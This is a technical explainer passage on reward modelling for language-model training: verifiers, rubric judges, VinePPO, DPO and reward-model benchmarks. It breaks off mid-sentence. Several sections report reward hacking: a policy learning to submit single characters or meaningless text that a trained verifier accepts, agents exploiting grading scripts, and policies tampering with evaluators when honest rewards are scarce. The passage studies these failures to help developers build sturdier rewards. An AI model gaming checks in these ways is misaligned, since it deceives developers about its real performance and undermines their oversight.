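No rule could score general requests, such as writing tasks, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for R1. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not favour answers just for being long. The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers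 labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek used learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training could lead the policy to exploit them. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern of overoptimisation.

The final stage, which combined rules and learned rewards, raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 75.6 to 92.3 percent. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement people would notice, because a language model judges the test and DeepSeek had used the test's prompt format to collect the preferences for its helpfulness model. R1 shared first place in a public ranking based on human votes, but that result reflects the whole training process.

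### Two methods that DeepSeek abandoned

DeepSeek also tried process reward models in training. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning or to tell whether a step was correct. Labels from models were unsatisfactory, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. They also write that a model trained on a learned process reward inevitably exploits it. They found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but the benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra resources.

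Their experiments with Monte Carlo tree search followed AlphaZero. They used a value network to guide the search for solutions, then trained both the policy and the value network on the results before the next round. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so the researchers limited how many the search could explore at each point, and it sometimes got stuck on poor solutions. They also found it difficult to train a value network accurate enough to improve from round to round. They caution that these failures don't rule out building a good reasoning model with either method.

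### Correct answers that rules reject

A rule can compare two numbers reliably, but it may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on four sets of maths problems. More than 99 percent of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14 percent of correct answers, and about 22 percent on the hardest set. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40 percent of correct answers. The correctness labels came from GPT-4o and agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

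The verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved problems whose answers were harder to match by rule. A verifier that works well at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves.

Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier. It accepts any answer that passes the rules and uses a small language model to check the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different verifiers and measured its average accuracy on six maths tests.

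| Verifier used in training | Accuracy at its best |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules, then an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same small model after extra training as a verifier | 55.6% |

Rules alone produced most of the gain. The ordinary small model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. A second check by a model added more on general science, 3.6 points, where the rules rejected more correct answers.

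Correct rewards may not account for all of the 14-point gain from rules. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes experiments on a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised its score on one of the same six tests by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Other model families gained little or got worse. The model may have seen the test during its original training, since it could often complete the problems from their opening words, but researchers still disagree about the cause. The differences between verifiers in the table are less open to this objection, because every run started from the same model.

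### The better verifier that failed in training

The last row of the table is surprising because extra training had made the small model a better verifier. On answers that the rules did not accept, it recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. This verifier seemed to work for about 450 rounds of training. Then the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's independent rating of the same answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to submit a single character or long meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct.

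When Huang and colleagues tested the ordinary small model directly, it also accepted many meaningless answers, but the policy never learned to exploit this flaw. They suspect their policy was too weak to find it. If so, the best result in the table might not hold for a stronger policy.

Another verifier, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing reasoning first. It accepted at most about 1 percent of the meaningless answers in the main tests, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning towards the wrong verdict, and that a model trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones learns to ignore such text. They tested only one verifier of this kind in training.

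### Random errors and errors that a policy can learn

To see why accuracy was such a poor guide, let a be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward is 1 − b for a correct answer and a for a wrong one. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

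If the errors are random, the policy should in theory learn at a speed proportional to J, learning nothing when J is 0 and getting worse when J is negative. Experimental results broadly match this, although wrongly accepted answers do more damage than wrongly rejected ones at the same J. Training can succeed despite many random errors. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a maths test, compared with 75.9 percent under correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30 percent.

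J doesn't measure whether the policy can learn to cause verifier errors. In experiments the review describes, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier. When a trigger for false acceptance worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it because it added too little reward.

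A rare flaw is more dangerous in training than in search. In the earlier example, the scorer always rewards a flaw found in one answer in a thousand. A best-of-16 search will include such an answer less than 2 percent of the time, and the risk stays the same from one search to the next. With 512 answers per training step, as in R1-Zero's training, about 40 percent of the early steps will include at least one flawed answer. Each time the scorer rewards one, the policy becomes more likely to produce another.

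GRPO makes this worse on hard questions. If a flawed answer is the only one of 16 to pass, its advantage is 3.87. If 12 honest answers also pass, its advantage is only 0.48. GRPO therefore reinforces the flawed answer about eight times as strongly when the policy cannot solve the problem honestly. This fits a finding in the review that policies able to tamper with their evaluator did so most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

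### Tests and answer keys are proxies too

Incomplete tests let wrong programs pass. HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, originally had few tests per problem. When researchers increased the number of tests 80-fold, the measured success rates of language models fell by up to 29 percent.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a benchmark of 500 software problems taken from real projects. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had requested. Because OpenAI chose problems that the model often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even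 if every other problem were sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be flawed.

All the leading models that OpenAI tested had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training. A model that remembers the original solution can guess an unstated requirement that a better programmer would miss. Developers who used such tests as a training reward would partly reward memorization.

Agents that use software tools can also exploit the scripts that grade them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi report, the exploit rates of 13 leading models ranged from 0 to 22.3 percent. When the researchers tightened the graders, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and task success did not change.

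Badly translated theorems, which a proof checker cannot detect, also occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five sets of formal maths problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

In maths and multiple-choice questions, poor reasoning can still produce a correct answer. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a right guess earns the same reward as a careful solution. Wang and colleagues argue that RLVR can therefore encourage guessing and invented explanations, even when the verifier scores every final answer correctly.

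Weak tests don't always damage training, however. Gupta and Joshi report one programming experiment in which leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Tasks with no answer key

Some questions have a known answer, such as a short explanation in science, but no simple rule can check whether a response matches it. Guo and colleagues found that a language model could judge these responses reliably by comparing them with a reference answer, provided the answer was no longer than a phrase or a sentence. Another method, which needs no verifier, measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning, and rewards reasoning that raises this probability.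 In one test on general questions, this score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a model verifier and 61 percent for rules. It still scores correct answers too low when they are worded differently from the reference.

A novel, a piece of personal advice or a new research idea has no reference answer. For tasks like these, developers can train an ordinary reward model on comparisons or use a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or picks the better of two answers. The written assessment is easier to inspect than a single number, but the judgment still comes from a learned model.

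A *rubric* divides the judgement into separate criteria. For advice about a fever, it might give 5 points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for asking the patient's age and 2 for plain language. A judge model checks each criterion, so an answer that meets only the first two gets 8 points out of 10. Although this looks more like a rule, the judge can misapply a criterion, and the rubric can leave out something important. The fever rubric has no penalty for recommending a dangerous dose, for example, so even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would not deduct points for one.

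Research from 2025 and 2026 found both problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, one weak judge wrongly approved 10.3 percent of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8 percent in science, measured against a panel of stronger models. During training on medical questions, the share of new approvals that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 percent. It showed no such growth with a stronger judge. But when other language models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. Those models can be wrong too, but the result suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric while getting worse on qualities the rubric did not include.

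Writing the rubric from a good reference answer helps. In one comparison, policies trained with such rubrics scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while policies trained with rubrics written without a reference scored 32.0. In another experiment, training with a judge that used a checklist produced better policies than training with specialised reward models, although the judge was less accurate on a standard test of reward models.

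A stronger judge may also make exploitation harder to see. Policies exploited judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever the judges' size. When the judge reasoned first, the policy learned to write answers that also got undeserved high scores from the separate "gold" judge used to measure true quality. Its answers won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing test. A high score from a second model is therefore weak evidence that the writing has improved.

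### Conditions that favour each kind of reward

Rule-based checks train better than learned rewards when a correct final answer covers most of what the developers want, the rules recognise nearly all correct answers, and the policy already solves some of the problems. Competition maths and well-tested programming tasks often meet these conditions. The advantage grows with the length of training, because a long run gives the policy more chances to find a flaw in a learned reward. The policy must also be unable to change the checks, since an agent that can edit its tests can pass them without solving the problem.

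When rules reject many correct answers, Huang and colleagues recommend adding a model to review the rejected ones, preferably one that gives only a verdict. Developers should prefer a fairly strict verifier to a lenient one that the policy can fool, because wrongly accepted answers can destroy learning, while wrongly rejected ones mostly slow it. This advice comes mostly from work on maths with a narrow group of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

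Learned rewards and rubrics are useful when no exact test exists for the important qualities. A short, cautious run with a learned reward can still improve a policy, as DeepSeek's 400 steps probably did. Rubrics work best when experts can list most of what makes an answer good. Rules that measure only what is easy to count, such as length or required phrases, would be just as easy to exploit and would miss more of the objective. A system that handles both kinds of task can combine rules and learned rewards, as R1 did by using rules for maths and code and learned scores for general requests.

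## When is it better to evaluate the policy directly?

GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1, needs no value network, because the policy's repeated attempts at a question show how hard that question is. Developers can extend this idea by estimating the value of a half-finished solution from many completions of it, training a policy on people's comparisons without first fitting a reward model, or comparing whole policies by their results. All of these methods still depend on some other judgement of quality, which can be wrong.

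### Finishing the task many times

A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a given state to the end of the task. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the share of K rollouts that succeed is an estimate of the state's value, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K)

With 16 rollouts and a true success rate of 50 percent, the standard error of the estimated success rate is √(0.25/16) = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. About one time in five, the estimate will fall below 35 percent or above 65 percent. Halving the error takes 64 rollouts. The error is smaller when the outcome is nearly certain. At a success rate of 95 percent, it is about 5.4 points with 16 rollouts.

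Rollouts are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel out over many training updates. A value network's errors may not cancel, because the network gives the same estimate every time it evaluates a given state and may overrate a whole class of similar states.

The errors don't cancel when a search keeps only the highest estimate. If five possible next steps all have a true success rate of 50 percent and each is estimated from 16 rollouts, the highest estimate will average 64 percent. This is the optimiser's curse again, but here a simple check is to run 16 fresh rollouts from the chosen step, which will average 50 percent.

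### Replacing a value network

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, uses a value network to assign credit to each step of an answer. The credit for a step, its *advantage*, is the value of the solution after the step minus its value before. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) kept the rest of PPO but replaced the network with nine rollouts from each step. If three of the nine rollouts succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step's advantage is 5/9, and training makes the step more probable.

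Two models trained on GSM8K and MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, scored higher on the test problems with VinePPO than with PPO, GRPO and three other methods. VinePPO's rollouts made each round of training slower than PPO's, but it reached PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed far fewer rounds.

| VinePPO compared with PPO | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
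| Time per round of training | up to 5 times longer | up to 2 times longer |
| Rounds needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time needed to match it | 3.0 times less | 1.5 times less |

VinePPO also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a value network for the larger model requires.

PPO's value network seemed well trained because its predictions explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in returns. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked those predictions against the average of 256 rollouts from each step, which has a standard error of at most 3.1 percentage points. For most of training, the step the network rated highest out of five candidates was the best one little more often than chance. A network can explain most of the variance by predicting higher returns for easier questions, but that doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution.

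The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised typical openings and couldn't generalise to the more varied steps that follow. Rollouts became more accurate towards the end because the policy's result was nearly settled by then, which probably explains much of their success. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within 5 points of the figure from 256 rollouts. Estimates from nine rollouts met this standard 70 to 90 percent of the time, but they could never meet it for a state valued at exactly 50 percent, because the closest possible results, four or five successes out of nine, are both 5.6 points off.

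The comparison with GRPO is less conclusive than the one with PPO. Each method trained on 64 answers per question, but this count leaves out VinePPO's extra rollouts. For a solution of ten steps, nine rollouts per step adds about 90 completions, and GRPO might also have improved if it had used that computation to generate more answers. Rollouts would take even more computation for recent reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Designers can use fewer rollouts, since VinePPO still trained reasonably well with one per step, although three worked better and nine better still.

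### The need for an answer key and a way back

Rollouts can guide both training and search. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran MCTS on a hard maths problem that Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved in only 8 of 128 attempts. They estimated the value of each partial solution with 128 rollouts, checked against the known answer. One search tree used as many as 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and could take half an hour. Much smaller samples would not have been enough, because at that success rate 16 rollouts from the start of the problem would all fail 36 percent of the time.

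Xiang and colleagues also trained process reward models (PRMs) on step labels, each estimated from 16 rollouts. More training questions made the PRMs more accurate and improved the searches they guided. But even the best PRM, trained on 7,086 questions, was far worse than a perfect scorer at choosing among finished solutions. They conclude that search is still much less efficient with PRMs than with pure Monte Carlo estimates, which are averages over rollouts.

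This comparison favours the rollouts because they were checked against known answers. In use, a PRM has to score solutions to problems whose answers are unknown. Rollouts can do this only if a program can check the result, as with code that has a full set of tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much a search could gain from more accurate values than of what developers should use to answer new questions. It also leaves out written proofs and scientific derivations, where the reasoning matters more than a final number.

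Good value estimates didn't guarantee an efficient search either. The MCTS run often abandoned partial solutions, probably because of its exploration bonus, including some from which every rollout had succeeded. A search that always extended the most promising partial solution backtracked less on the same problem.

A process reward model (PRM) trained on rollouts needs most of its computation before it is used, when the rollouts are run to label its training data. The largest training set had 97,000 solutions. If each had ten steps, labeling them took about 15 million rollouts. After training, each score takes only one pass through a network.

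Rollouts also require returning to the same state repeatedly. With a language model, this only takes feeding in the text written so far. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the idea from a 2015 algorithm whose inventors thought its use was limited because few environments allow such resets. For example, a robot can't undo spilling a glass of water or an agent sending an email. A simulator allows resets, but the estimates then include the simulator's errors.

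### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model but has the same goal as RLHF with a KL penalty. It seeks the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, π_ref. For any one prompt, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

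π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this reward into the goal gives β log Z − β × KL(π from π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π and a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is π = π*.

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it for a language model. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so Z cancels. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

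−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training lowers this loss by changing the policy itself.

Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 under the reference policy and rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. Someone who saw only the two policies could recover the difference in reward. The score β log(π/π_ref) is 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B, so the scores differ by 1, as the true rewards do. A policy trained with DPO therefore contains a reward function, and developers can use it to score answers as they would use a reward model.

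Like any learned reward, this hidden reward is fitted to limited data, so DPO can overoptimise too, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found. The loss suggests two causes. First, as in ordinary preference learning, the loss sets no limit on the score gap between two answers that people compared only once, so training can keep pushing the rejected answer's probability towards 0, whatever the value of β. Second, the loss ignores every answer outside the pair. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 20 to 10 percent while the rejected answer's falls from 30 to 1 percent, the loss improves, even though the total probability of all other answers, which nobody has compared, rises from 50 to 89 percent.

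### Why the longer route often works better

By 2024, several groups had found that fitting a reward model and then training against it produced better policies than DPO. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared DPO with PPO and argued that DPO does worse when the comparisons cover too little of what the policy can write. The advantage of using a reward model seems odd, because *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins by proving that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model also can't add information about what people want, because it learns from the same comparisons.

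Their experiments used a standard summarisation task and trained every policy with the DPO loss, so that differences between DPO and PPO would not affect the results. One policy trained only on the original comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model fitted to those same comparisons ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, clearly preferred the second policy's summaries. A round of this online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements. With less preference data, the online method still led by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate.

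Since both policies used the DPO loss, the gain must come from using a reward model to label the policy's own fresh answers. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so the quantity of new samples seems unimportant. The gain also remained when all the original comparisons came from one policy, so it didn't depend on a varied set of comparisons.

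They favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training only has to find a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the comparisons. Supporting this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy.

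If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when writing is no harder than judging, and two cases support this. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. It gave no improvement when quality was measured by ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write a high-scoring summary by copying it.

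Both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave a policy few options, so the original comparisons may already cover most of them, as Xu and colleagues would also predict. A reward model that never sees the reference summaries can hardly learn ROUGE-L, so the second case may show only that a poor reward model doesn't help. The practical finding is better supported than the theory, although nearly all these experiments are about summarisation.

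### When the wording changes

Swamy and colleagues also found that a DPO policy's implicit reward was less accurate on new comparisons than a separate reward model trained from the same starting network on the same data. They again attribute this to the difficulty of generation, because the DPO network has to generate answers as well as judge them.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes that part of the account. The researchers trained a small language model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, in general, very hard to find. The hidden reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model, but the same language model could not produce any correct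 routes. The paper also proves that a hidden reward can separate right from wrong answers by a margin of δ while the probability of a right answer increases by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds the answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still need about 45 million attempts.

Their explanation is that the hidden reward depends too much on the exact words. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. The hidden reward is instead computed from the probabilities of individual words, and raising the probability of one word takes probability from the alternatives, including its synonyms.

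In a simple test, models learned to prefer four answers agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the hidden reward was right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger sets of comparisons. The table shows the share of new comparisons that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

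| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The hidden reward did better than a separate reward model in one important case, when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why. The usual advice to prefer a separate reward model therefore holds best when new answers resemble the training data in content but are worded differently. This is often true of a policy's new answers to familiar kinds of question.

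The two papers disagree less than their explanations suggest. Razin and colleagues measured how well each reward ranks answers, and they accept that the difficulty of writing answers may still explain why DPO produces weaker policies. A developer who already has a DPO policy should test its implicit reward before using it to score answers in a best-of-N search.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

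DPO and ordinary reward models both assume that each answer has a single score. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Swamy and colleagues note that differences between raters often produce such cycles, and large datasets have to combine many raters' preferences.

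A reward model fitted to cyclic preferences still produces scores, and they can mislead. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 90 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score because B wins most often overall. A best-of-N search would then return B whenever it was among the candidates, even if A was too and most people prefer A to B.

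Another approach treats training as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when people prefer its answer. Researchers look for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium. In the example, that policy gives A 57 percent of the time, B 29 percent and C 14 percent. A policy that always gave B would lose to A 60 percent of the time, and one that always gave A would lose to C 70 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues proposed this approach for language models in 2023 and called it Nash learning from human feedback.

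A policy can learn the game by playing against itself. If it starts with equal probabilities, B does best, winning 60 percent of its comparisons when ties with itself count as half a win. But as B becomes more common, A starts to do better, and as A becomes more common, C starts to do better. Simple training can keep cycling among A, B and C, so self-play methods average the policies from different stages of training or penalize moving away from a reference policy.

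Such training still requires millions of pairwise judgments. In practice, a learned model makes most of them by predicting which of two answers is preferred. This model can represent cyclic preferences, but a policy can exploit its errors as it would a reward model's. An equilibrium may also be the wrong goal. If the three people in the first example each use the system separately, giving each person their own favourite would please all of them more than a random mixture.

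### Judging a new policy from old records

When running a policy is too dangerous or expensive, *off-policy evaluation* can use records of what happened under another policy to estimate how well the new one would have done. A hospital, for instance, could use its records of past treatments and their results to evaluate a new treatment policy.

The most direct method weights each recorded outcome by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the records come from the coin-flipping agent at the mouth of the corridor, and the new policy always enters. Runs that took the near reward get a weight of 0, and runs that entered get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Half the runs entered and earned 0.81, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 2 × 0.81 = 0.81, the new policy's true value.

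This method needs no fitted model, but it becomes unreliable over long sequences of decisions. Suppose the old policy made ten choices in each run by flipping a coin, and the new policy always makes one particular choice. On average, only one run in 1,024 will match what the new policy would do. A matching run gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get 0. With 1,000 recorded runs, there is a 38 percent chance that none match and the estimate is 0, whatever the new policy is worth.

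A value function or environment model fitted to the records can use all the runs, including partial matches, so its estimates vary much less. But those estimates can be biased, especially for actions the old policy seldom took, which are often the ones a new policy would change. MuZero's learned models had the same weakness.

A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the fitted value and adds the weighted average of the fitted model's errors on the recorded runs. If a fitted model puts the corridor at 0.6, the correction is 0.5 × 2 × (0.81 − 0.6) = 0.21, and adding it to 0.6 gives the right value of 0.81. The estimate is right on average if either the fitted values or the old policy's probabilities are correct, but it still varies widely when few runs match.

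In medicine, both methods may give wrong answers. Doctors don't record the probability of each decision, so analysts have to estimate it. Doctors also respond to things that aren't in the records. If they give a drug mainly to patients who look especially ill, the drug will seem harmful under either method, and more records of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

### Where direct evaluation works best

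Rollouts are most useful for maths problems with known answers, code with thorough tests, board games and simulated robots. In these domains, the computer can repeat a task from any point and score each result with a rule that takes little computation, so running more rollouts gives a more accurate value estimate. Rollouts are better suited to training than to answering new questions, because the answer key is available during training and each rollout helps improve a policy that developers will use many times.

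Direct evaluation is poorly suited to detecting rare disasters. If a policy fails catastrophically once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98 percent chance that 16 rollouts will all miss the failure. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For cars and medical treatments, most of those runs have to be simulated, so the accuracy of the evaluation is limited by the accuracy of the simulator.

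When people's judgement is the only standard, as in most writing and advice, DPO is a reasonable choice if the existing comparisons cover the kinds of answers the policy will give. It is also simpler to run and takes less compute. If the policy is likely to give answers unlike those in the comparisons, a separate reward model can judge them, though less reliably the more they differ.

Direct comparison is a good way to choose between two finished systems in almost any domain where people can try them safely. It is a single decision, so the amount of human judgement needed is manageable. If people compare the systems' answers to 400 different requests, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. Using the reward model from training would take less human effort, but it would favour whichever system had learned to exploit that model's errors.

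## How can a learned reward be tested and its errors limited?

Developers who rely on a learned reward need to find its errors before a search or training run exploits them. They usually set aside some labelled pairs of answers and count how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. This test is easy to run and rules out bad models, but a model that does well on it can still fail when a search or training run optimises against it, as happened with the robot rewards that Tien and colleagues trained.

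Test accuracy is a limited guide to how well a learned reward will work once it is optimised. The main reason, given in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), is that accuracy measures performance only on data like the test data, and optimising a reward necessarily changes the data. Accuracy also counts every pair equally, so it is barely affected by the rare flaws among the top scores that ruin a best-of-N search.

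### What a benchmark score predicts

*RewardBench* (2024) turned the accuracy test into a public benchmark. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a test that does better. They began by measuring the damage directly. For each reward model, they ran best-of-N on 500 maths problems with N up to 1,024 and fitted the best-of-N curve from Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd), to both the proxy score and the true reward, which here was the share of correct answers. Their *degree of overoptimisation* is

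γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve

(This γ is not the discount factor.) A perfect proxy would have a γ of 0. If the true curve is d(1 − 0.3d) and the proxy curve is d(1 − 0.1d), the true reward peaks at about N = 43, and γ is 0.63 at N = 1,024.

Across 14 open reward models, γ was closely related to how well best-of-64 and PPO performed. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 generated solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested 16 smaller benchmark designs to see which would predict it. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that each benchmark's scores account for, with solutions from two different policies.

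| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², Mistral-based policy | r², Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled copies of one solution | 0.21 | 0.07 |
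| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row shows the design of RewardBench's maths section, which predicts almost nothing. The correct solutions were written by people and averaged 219 tokens, while the wrong ones were written by a machine and averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length or style without checking any maths. Making the correct and wrong solutions look alike removes that shortcut. Taking wrong solutions from many models helps because an optimised policy will also produce many kinds of mistake, and three restyled copies of one wrong solution don't add that variety.

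Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only for its correlation with γ. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for the results of PPO training, while another had more than 0.83 for the latter. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law. With at most 14 reward models, though, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance.

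Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder version of RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Outside one small subset, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on the original. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark. In June 2026, *Beyond Rubrics* used it to test language-model judges.

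Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks (an r² of about 0.76), so the benchmark is useful for choosing a scorer for a modest search. But the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Best-of-16 also moves only 1.8 nats from the reference policy, and rare flaws that would dominate a search of 1,000 answers hardly show up among 16.

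The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. Low scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to about the same result if they came from the same family as the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies, because they started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the reward model. They describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

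### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A benchmark tests a sample of a reward model's judgements. In a simulated task where the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the numbers without changing how the reward ranks policies. A sensible distance measure has to ignore both changes.

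The metrics that Skalse and colleagues define do this in three steps. Pick any fixed policy and let V be its value function under the reward R. Replace each reward by

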